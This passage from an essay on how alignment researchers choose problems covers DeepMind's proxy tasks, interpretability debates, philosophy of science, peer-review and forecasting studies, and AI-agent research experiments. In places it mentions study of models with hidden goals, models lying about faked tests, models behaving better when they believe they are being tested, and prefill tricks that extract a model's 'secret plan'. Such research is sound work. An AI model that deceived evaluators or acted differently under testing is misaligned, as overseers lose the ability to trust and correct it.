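Google DeepMind now recommends that a project have a *North Star*, a stepping stone towards making advanced AI go well, and a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure on current models. Success at the proxy task has to be something that would convince researchers they had made progress towards the North Star.

| North Star | Proxy task | How the task could mislead |
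|---|---|---|
| Find hidden goals in future systems | Find a goal that colleagues have planted in a model | In one such exercise, searchers also had training data containing suspicious documents |
| Detect deception | Catch a current model lying, for example about faked tests | A detector may notice only explicit admissions |
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Make a current model stop treating a test as a test | The intervention may cause misbehaviour of its own |

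Nanda selects problems that people have to solve for advanced AI to go well, that suit interpretability researchers' skills, and that these researchers can study on today's models. His team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, and invents a new method only if those fail.

Researchers may also begin with curiosity and no specific task. They then set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and look for a prediction that would test what they think they have found. The prediction should be about the model's behaviour, such as that a certain change will make it blackmail someone more often, because a claim stated only in interpretability terms is weaker evidence. Researchers who haven't found such a test may extend the time once.

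The Sonnet 4.5 work follows these rules less closely than the Google DeepMind team's use of it suggests. It began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads the group, finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result but not for reaching it. The Google DeepMind team reports his view and replies that his group can work with looser rules than most because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

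Critics objected in 2026 that the measure will displace work aimed at understanding models. Interpretability researchers put extra effort into working with a model's internals, but on a proxy task they compete with people who don't. Over time, the surviving projects would be the ones that beat simple methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critics point to tools that use one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Such a tool can score well even though its developers can't tell which part of the activity produced a description, and it may describe things that aren't there.

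The team had partly anticipated this objection. A proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers might have to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. But such tasks help only if managers and funders keep choosing them over tasks that are easier to do well on.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares experiments on a model's behaviour to adding print statements to a faulty program, which gives the programmer only a few clues at a time. He compares interpretability to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why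 a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks measurable results. Researchers can switch off everything outside the *circuit*, the part of a network that they believe produces a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, a circuit for a simple language task involved over two dozen components with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this in small models that it trains from scratch to be easy to read, and it has yet to show that the technique works on existing models. Gao also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

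In a comment, a reader doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because an AI absorbs far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The reader asked how Gao's goal would differ from the pragmatic one if he settled for less. The reader still wanted people to pursue full understanding, and Google DeepMind also calls it one reasonable bet among several. Google DeepMind and Gao disagree mainly about how many people should work on it and how to judge their work. Google DeepMind would judge ambitious work by its usefulness on tasks, as it does everything else. That would be unfair to a method that needs ten years to become useful. Gao's strict measures also have a weakness, because when one technique after another scores zero, researchers can't tell whether they are getting any closer.

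### Is there one bottleneck?

The same argument applies to alignment as a whole. In 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if a problem has a bottleneck, work on any other part is worthless unless its solution will still apply once the bottleneck is removed.

Machine translation shows why work on an entry point might not stay useful. For decades the bottleneck was getting enough knowledge of language into a computer, and many researchers wrote grammar rules by hand. Most of those rules were discarded when other researchers learned to extract that knowledge from large amounts of text. Collections of human-translated sentences became more useful because the new programs learned from them. By Wentworth's standard, someone working in 1980 would have done better to collect translations than to write rules.

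Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that many fields advance without having one central difficulty. Treatment of the most common childhood leukaemia is a good example. In the 1960s about one child in ten with the disease survived for five years, and today about nine in ten do. Doctors achieved this largely by combining drugs, adjusting doses and preventing infections, and no single discovery accounts for most of the improvement.

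Wentworth's argument fits a plan that fails unless every part works, while Greenblatt's fits a plan in which each part helps on its own. If a plan needs two parts, one with a 1% chance of success and one with a 50% chance, raising the second to 90% raises the plan's chance only from 0.5% to 0.9%. But if five safeguards each stop 20% of the accidents that get past the others, together they stop 67%.

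Readers of Google DeepMind's article had a similar dispute. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world, so asking for a plan steers people away from the most important discoveries. Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right about the past, but that doesn't establish whether alignment has a bottleneck. Researchers who disagree about what the alignment problem is will probably also disagree about whether it has one.

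Wentworth's question is useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion. A researcher may not know how the bottleneck will disappear, but she can imagine three or four ways and count those in which her result would still matter.

A researcher can lose touch with the main problem by being too concrete or too abstract. She might catalogue the quirks of a single language model and learn nothing about the next one, or start from the nature of algorithms in general and never get as far as a system that anyone will build. Either approach might reach the answer eventually, but developers won't wait. The aim is to find the narrowest project whose success would still be enough to solve the main problem. Which project that is depends on how she expects AI to develop. If language models will soon become dangerous with only minor changes, a close study of current models is a good choice, and a general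 theory of minds will probably arrive too late. If dangerous systems will work quite differently, the general theory may be the better choice.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a line of research by its record of predicting surprising facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he judged whole *research programmes*, each a series of theories built around a core that scientists refuse to give up. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, for instance, Newton's followers kept his law of gravitation and looked for another body that might be pulling on the planet.

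A programme is *progressive* if its new versions predict facts that nobody would otherwise expect and some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A programme is *degenerating* if it makes no new predictions or its predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained it afterwards.

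By this standard, tournament chess was doing poorly as a way to study intelligence, even though its programs got stronger every year. The programs did what their makers expected, and researchers learned few new facts about thinking from them. Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. An important prediction about them failed, but they also led to unplanned discoveries. Google DeepMind chose to put less effort into them without calling them useless, which fits that record.

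Lakatos did not say when researchers should abandon a degenerating programme. He accepted that such a programme can recover, and some have. Most AI researchers had given up on neural networks by the early 1970s, but today every leading AI system is one. Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend called his theory "anarchism in disguise" because, according to PhilPapers, it never requires scientists to leave a degenerating programme for a progressive one.

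They could hardly have learned this from the theory, because a programme's record is only part of what they need to know. They also have to consider what else they could work on and how long they can wait. A professor with a permanent job may reasonably stay with a struggling idea for twenty years. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years, so it has reason to drop such an idea much sooner, even if it judges the idea's prospects as the professor does.

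### Three checks

Before choosing a simpler problem as a stand-in, a researcher can state in one sentence what makes the central problem hard. A researcher who can't do this can't tell whether the simpler problem leaves that difficulty out.

The next check is whether the stand-in keeps that feature.

| Stand-in | What makes the central problem hard | Does the stand-in keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect bacteria, for heredity | Nobody knows what carries traits or how organisms copy it | Yes, because the viruses do little except copy themselves |
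| Chess, for general intelligence | People face more options than they can list, and can't score the results exactly | No, because there are about 40 legal moves and a clear winner |
| A model with a planted goal, for hidden goals in future systems | Nobody knows whether there is a hidden goal or what it is | Partly, because the searchers know there is one |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for future models that recognise tests | The model behaves better when it believes someone is testing it | Yes, although future models may be harder to steer |

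A realistic stand-in can fail this check when an artificial one passes. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by making a model begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is". A reader of the Google DeepMind article pointed out that this works partly because current models don't check for the trick. An artificial model trained to recognize it might better show what will work on more capable systems. If no available stand-in keeps the difficult feature, the Google DeepMind team usually advises waiting for better models.

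Researchers also need to repeat this check as the work goes on by trying the result on something closer to the real target. Anthropic did this with its weak-to-strong method, which failed to transfer to a production model.

The last check is to write down, before starting, what result would end the work. ARC's Michael Winer came close to this when he named continued failure to find good toy examples as a warning sign, though he set no date. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders could have set a firmer condition, such as "We will stop if our detectors don't beat ordinary ones on unfamiliar data in at least three of five tasks by June."

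How long to keep trying an idea depends on how quickly a good one would show signs of success. Suppose that one idea in ten is good, that a good idea has a 50% chance of showing a sign of success in any two-week period, and that a bad one never does. After four weeks without a sign, the chance that the idea is good has fallen from 10% to 2.7%, and it makes sense to stop. If a good idea instead has only a 10% chance of showing a sign in each period, the chance that it is good after four weeks without one is still 8.3%, and a researcher who always stopped then would abandon 81% of her good ideas.

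Google DeepMind concedes that short time limits may miss some breakthroughs, and allows longer ones for work such as designing new kinds of network. It also recommends talking to someone outside the project when the time runs out, because people who have spent months on an idea are usually the last to notice that it has stopped helping.

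## Predicting which angles will pay off, and spreading effort across them

A researcher whose time limit on an idea runs out needs another, and funders nearly always have more applicants than money. Both want to back the ideas most likely to succeed. How much effort they should put into choosing depends on how well anyone can predict success, which researchers have tested by comparing past predictions with later outcomes.

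### Can anyone rank proposals by promise?

The philosopher Jamie Shaw argued in 2022 that for much of science, nobody can predict which lines of research will pay off. According to Fischer, Shaw separates *urgent science*, which has a deadline because people need the result, from *luxury science*, which has none. Developing a vaccine in a pandemic is urgent, while testing whether black holes emit the radiation Stephen Hawking predicted is a luxury. For luxury science, Shaw accepts the *equivalence principle*, that funders can treat every proposal as equally promising, which makes choosing among them a matter of taste.

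Part of his argument comes from Feyerabend. Reviewers judge a proposal against current knowledge, but research can change that knowledge. For example, the philosopher Derek Turner claimed that nobody would ever know what colour the dinosaurs were. Palaeontologists then found that some fossils preserve the tiny structures that held the pigment.

Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, replies that one can often judge research without predicting its results. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but an engineer can judge whether an experiment is good enough to help find out. Virmajoki also suggests that philosophers list several possible futures for science and ask which of them a criterion for choosing research prepares for. Continuing work on a rival theory, for example, is useful if the accepted theory fails but otherwise wastes money.

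Shaw also draws on several dozen studies that compared reviewers' scores with later success, usually measured in citations. He reads them as showing that reviewers predict success fairly well up to about five years ahead and extremely poorly after that.

Fischer objects that luxury science has deadlines too. If a project takes too long to produce anything, researchers leave it, and the results may never come. Particle physicists worry that without a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no experiment to train on. Fischer agrees that foundational research is harder to predict, but he thinks this is because it isn't aimed at a well-defined need.

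This gives physicists a reason to want results soon, but it doesn't improve their forecasts. Alignment is urgent by Shaw's definition, but someone choosing a ten-year line of alignment research still has to guess whether it will pay off.

If people can predict about five years ahead, funders could decide in stages. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, recommend adjusting support as a project develops instead of judging its worth only once, at the start. Shaw reasonably worries about relying on short-term success, because a new approach often raises more problems than it solves in its first years. Funders who review projects in stages therefore have to ask whether each one is responding well to its problems, not only whether it has solved them.

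### How well reviewers' scores predict results

The largest tests of reviewers come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose panels rank each application from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Two economists followed 137,215 grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same field and year, and allowed for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. A score about ten points worse still meant 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, so the reviewers had seen something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

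Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range that matters when the NIH can fund only a small share of applications. They found that scores in this range distinguished poorly between more and less productive grants. *Research Funding* describes the predictions as barely better than chance and the differences in median productivity as trivial. It also cites two earlier studies, of more than 400 and of 1,492 applications, that found the same.

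The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. In the economists' data, the median grant received 116 citations and the mean was 291, because a few grants received thousands. Fifteen per cent of the mean is about 43 citations, far less than the standard deviation of 574. If citations are as skewed as the median and mean suggest, then of two grants ten points apart, the better-scored one would get more citations only about 53% of the time. This difference is clear when averaged over 137,215 grants, but it is almost no help in choosing between two of them.

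*Research Funding* therefore argues for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove weak proposals and funders draw lots among the rest. Several countries already use lotteries for part of their funding, mostly in programmes for unconventional research. For luxury science, Shaw would draw lots after only a basic screening.

Based on the economists' figures, if the NIH drew lots among the best-scored 20% of applications instead of funding the top 10%, the average score would get roughly five points worse and citations would fall by roughly 8%. That loss may be worth accepting in exchange for less time spent writing and reviewing applications and a better chance for unusual ideas. Drawing lots among all applicants is riskier. Both analyses cover only grants that the NIH funded, so they don't establish how well reviewers recognise hopeless proposals. Both also rely heavily on counts of papers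 and citations, and scientists sometimes cite a paper to refute it.

### Language models as forecasters

AI researchers have a smaller prediction problem that is easier to test. They can describe two ideas for improving a model, ask which will score higher on a set of benchmarks, and then look up the answer.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected 1,585 such pairs. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. A model the team trained on the outcomes of earlier research was right 77% of the time.

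The team also gave 45 of the harder pairs to 25 experts on language processing. Five experts worked on each prediction and together spent over 45 minutes on it. They got 22 pairs right, and the trained model got 29. Random guessing would get between 16 and 29 right about 96% of the time, so this comparison alone doesn't prove much about the model. But even with five specialists pooling their judgement on each pair, the experts did no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, the model's accuracy was 63.6%.

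Experts have done poorly in other experiments too. Wen and colleagues report that their AI agents succeeded with many approaches to weak-to-strong supervision that the researchers had expected to fail. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the human researchers worked on failures they had already written papers about. For three of the seven failures, none of their methods made a model safer without making it significantly worse at general tasks. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after a first test.

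Models have become better at forecasting since 2025, or at least researchers have learned what helps. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained much smaller models, with eight billion parameters, to compare ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked models to predict the score an idea would reach, which is harder than picking the better of two. It also points out that an agent makes such predictions whenever it decides what to try, even if nobody asks for them.

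The most useful evidence is in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which used over 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings, representing more than 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Language models ranked untried changes better when given lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting. Their score rose by 0.27 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. When agents could test only a limited number of ideas, lessons from the same setting increased their best improvement by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings increased it by 11.6%. In tests with 13 language models, adding these lessons sometimes helped more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer.

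A forecaster that is right 64% of the time is valuable to someone with many decisions to make. An agent that can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would pick the better one about 64 times, instead of about 50 by guessing. Someone choosing a direction for the next five years makes that decision once and benefits much less from the same accuracy. She is also likely to be choosing among directions with few past experiments, and the models' forecasts improved when they had past experiments to learn from.

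### Why the best approach should not get everyone

If researchers can't predict well which approaches will work, their field can spread its effort across several. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a field should often do this even when it can predict well, because each extra person on an approach usually adds less than the one before. He called dividing effort this way the division of cognitive labour.

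Suppose ten researchers are looking for the cause of a disease and have two theories. Theory A has a 60% chance of being right and theory B has a 30% chance, and they can't both be right. Anyone working on the right theory has a 30% chance of proving it within five years, independently of the others. With $n$ people on A, the chance that one of them succeeds is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.7^n).$$

The formula for B uses 0.3 instead of 0.6. The last column of the table gives the result if the researchers had the odds backwards, and A has a 30% chance and B a 60% chance.

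| People on A | People on B | Chance of success | If the odds were backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 71.8% | 58.9% |
| 6 | 4 | **75.7%** | 72.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 74.9% | **74.9%** |

The tenth person on A adds less than one percentage point, while the first person on B adds nine. The best split has four people working on a theory that is probably wrong. None of them has to believe the theory, because pursuing a theory is different from accepting it.

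In this example, splitting the group matters far more than knowing which theory is better. An even split raises the chance of success by nearly 17 percentage points, while knowing the odds and choosing the best split adds less than one more. A field that can't tell which of its approaches is best may therefore lose very little, provided it works on several.

If each researcher had only a 3% chance of proving the right theory, the tenth person on A would add almost as much as the first, and all ten should work on A. Splitting can also be a mistake when a problem needs a large team or an expensive machine, because half a team may achieve nothing.

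### Credit for being first

Nobody assigns scientists to theories this way. If each of the ten chose the theory most likely to be right, they would all choose A. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can lead to a better result than a pure love of truth. Suppose each researcher wants to be the one who makes the discovery. With all ten on A, each has a 5.8% chance of that, and someone who moves to B alone has a 9% chance. People keep moving until eight are on A and two are on B, when nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then 71.8%, fairly close to the best possible.

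In 2003, Michael Strevens asked why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival finishes a week later. He answered that society gains almost nothing from a second discovery of the same thing. Researchers who earn credit only by being first must consider how likely others are to beat them, so fewer work on long shots than if every success earned credit. Strevens argued that this brings the distribution of effort close to what is best for society.

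Kitcher and Strevens both assume that researchers know, at least roughly, how likely each approach is to succeed, but the studies of reviewers and experts give reason to doubt this. Fischer notes that credit for being first can also lead scientists to publish quickly instead of making sure that others can reproduce the result. Such credit also works only if people recognise a discovery. In alignment, they can recognise a higher benchmark score but don't agree on what would count as solving the central problem, so credit is likely to draw people towards benchmarks.

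### Mavericks and followers

Most fields have more than two approaches, and researchers find out how good an approach is by trying it. In 2009 Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated this process using a landscape. Each location represents an approach to a research topic, and its height represents how significant the results would be. The simulated scientists can see a location's height only if someone has visited it. *Followers* prefer approaches that others have already tried, while *mavericks* avoid them.

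The mavericks found the peaks much more often, and adding a few of them to a group of followers helped the whole group. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a field benefits from having both.

Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed this in 2015. They traced the conclusion to errors in the original study, and found that deliberately looking for untried approaches is not always the best strategy. Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape had smooth hills, so good approaches were usually near other good ones. The 2015 study also tried a rugged landscape, where a small change can make a good approach useless, and found that learning from other people's results helped much less there.

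Nobody knows how rugged the landscape of a real field is, so the simulation can't determine how many mavericks that field needs. Kitcher's argument doesn't depend on ruggedness, only on diminishing returns.

### How cautious scientists are

In a 2015 paper, Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analyzed 6.4 million papers from 1934 to 2008 to see what biomedical scientists do in practice. They treated each chemical as a point in a network and linked two chemicals when a paper connected them. A cautious paper returns to a known link, while a risky one adds a new chemical or connects two distant parts of the network.

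Risky papers were rare, and more than 60% of the papers made no new connection. Risky papers were more likely to be highly cited, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. Prizewinners had taken more of these risks. It is therefore sensible for a scientist who needs steady publications to stay close to what she knows. Reviewers give her little reason to change: across 32,546 NIH applications, novelty contributed only 1.4 points to the overall score, compared with 6.7 for significance.

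Rzhetsky, Foster, Evans and a colleague then estimated how this caution affects the efficiency of discovery. They worked out the strategy that best explained thirty years of papers and patents, and tested it against thousands of alternatives on part of the network. Chemists built outward from well-known molecules, which was efficient while little of the network was known. Once a field had matured, this strategy led them to repeat work around the same molecules, and riskier strategies found new links with far fewer experiments.

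Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, because fewer people repeated them. Records of past experiments, including failures, now also improve forecasting models. Wen and colleagues point out that AI agents record every dead end by default, which human scientists seldom do.

The network is limited as evidence about good research because every true link counts as one discovery, regardless of its importance. A scientist who spends years on one well-known molecule may learn more that matters to patients than someone who finds ten links between obscure molecules.

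### How far from existing knowledge to aim

Risk-taking can also go too far. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) use a mathematical model to work out how far a new question should be from existing knowledge. They begin with Medawar's advice, which they note is hard to follow because importance and solubility both depend on what people already know.

In their model, questions lie along a line and neighbouring questions have similar answers. Once someone answers one question, people can make a good guess about those nearby, and the guesses get worse with distance. Let $q$ be the distance at which a guess based on a single known answer becomes useless. If two known questions are a distance $d$ apart, people can use both answers to guess at the questions in between. Averaged over the gap, the uncertainty of these guesses is $d/6$, so the value of what people know there is

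$$d\left(1 - \frac{d}{6q}\right),$$

as long as $d$ is at most $4q$. Beyond that, the guesses in the middle are useless and people ignore them. With $q = 10$, a researcher who answers a question outside existing knowledge adds this much:

| Distance from the nearest known question | Value added |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 13.3 |
| 30 | **15.0** |
| 40 | 13.3 |
| 60 | 11.5 |

A question at a distance of 10 adds little because people could already guess its answer fairly well. A question at 60 leaves a gap where neither answer helps. The best distance is in between, at $3q$.

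Carnehl and Schneider find that researchers left to themselves choose questions closer to existing knowledge than this, because more distant questions are harder to answer and the researchers bear the burden of the search. These researchers also fail too often.

A *moonshot*, a discovery further out than seems best at the time, can still be worthwhile because it makes the next researcher's task easier. Suppose one researcher answers the question at 60, which adds 11.5. The next can then answer the question at 30, which closes the gap and adds another 18.5. Two successive steps of 30 would have reached the same total of 30, but having the answer at 60 makes the second researcher's starting guess half as uncertain as it would be without it. Two cautious steps of 10 would have added only 16.7 in total.

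In the model, moonshots are worthwhile only if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Funders who want moonshots have to encourage researchers to attempt them, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

The model gives every question on the line the same value, which doesn't suit a field with one central problem. For alignment researchers, an answer about very capable systems is worth more than one about a small AI system at the same distance from current knowledge. But the model does explain why a distant result can be useful before anyone can apply it. For example, a theorem about an idealised AI might help experimenters choose what to test on systems between that ideal and today's.

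### Giving AI agents different starting points

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 used AI agents to run experiments on how a field divides its effort. Such experiments are easy to run with agents but hard to run with scientists, because scientists choose their own problems.

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents working on weak-to-strong supervision. They gave each agent in the first team a different research direction to start with, and let the agents in the second choose their own. The first team improved much faster and ended with a higher score. The agents in the second team soon converged on a few kinds of method, especially *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own answers.

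The directions worked best when they were vague. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with those. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and many that sounded principled didn't work. An agent tends to finish a specific idea before trying something else, but a vague direction lets it change its plan after a bad early result.

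In August, Chen and colleagues started each of 30 runs with an idea from experienced safety researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The results were about equally good. All five agents in a run received the same human idea, so it changed where they started without making them any more different from each other. The comparison therefore tested something different from the April work, whose result it seems to contradict.

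Chen and colleagues also tested different starting points for finding methods to make a model resist disguised harmful requests. They gave seven teams no human idea, seven teams one shared idea, and seven teams a different idea for each of their five agents. To measure variety, they sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the *entropy*, which is 0 bits when every method belongs to one family and 3 bits when all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to nearly four equally common families, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5, or nearly three. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were at about 0.4 bits, with most of their methods in a single family. The teams with five ideas did no better than the others.

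The results are compatible, because in April the agents stayed different and the team did better, while in August the differences vanished too early to help much. The instructions probably contributed to this convergence. The August agents could drop the human idea once another method clearly won, and they could all read a shared leaderboard and copy the leading method's code. But the April agents also shared their findings, so sharing alone doesn't explain the convergence.

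The tasks also differed. The August agents began with a survey of published methods, and for some failures one method dominated. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts followed the same earlier paper. Variety is worth less when a good method is already known. In April the best published method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so the agents had more to gain by looking elsewhere. The April evidence is also weaker because it comes from comparing only two teams, and some of the difference may be luck.

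Wen and colleagues suggest it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity" in choosing what to try. Their result favours diversity, at least for problems where a program can score each attempt within hours. When an attempt takes years, researchers can't try nearly as many, so taste is more useful to them, even if it is only slightly better than chance.

Researchers who want agents to keep exploring probably have to enforce it throughout the work. Chen and colleagues tried this by having a second AI reject any method it found too predictable. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap, up from 23%, but it did worse than the ordinary one when an AI tried to provoke sycophancy in conversation. On power seeking, the share stayed at 41%, but the more unusual method did much better in conversation.
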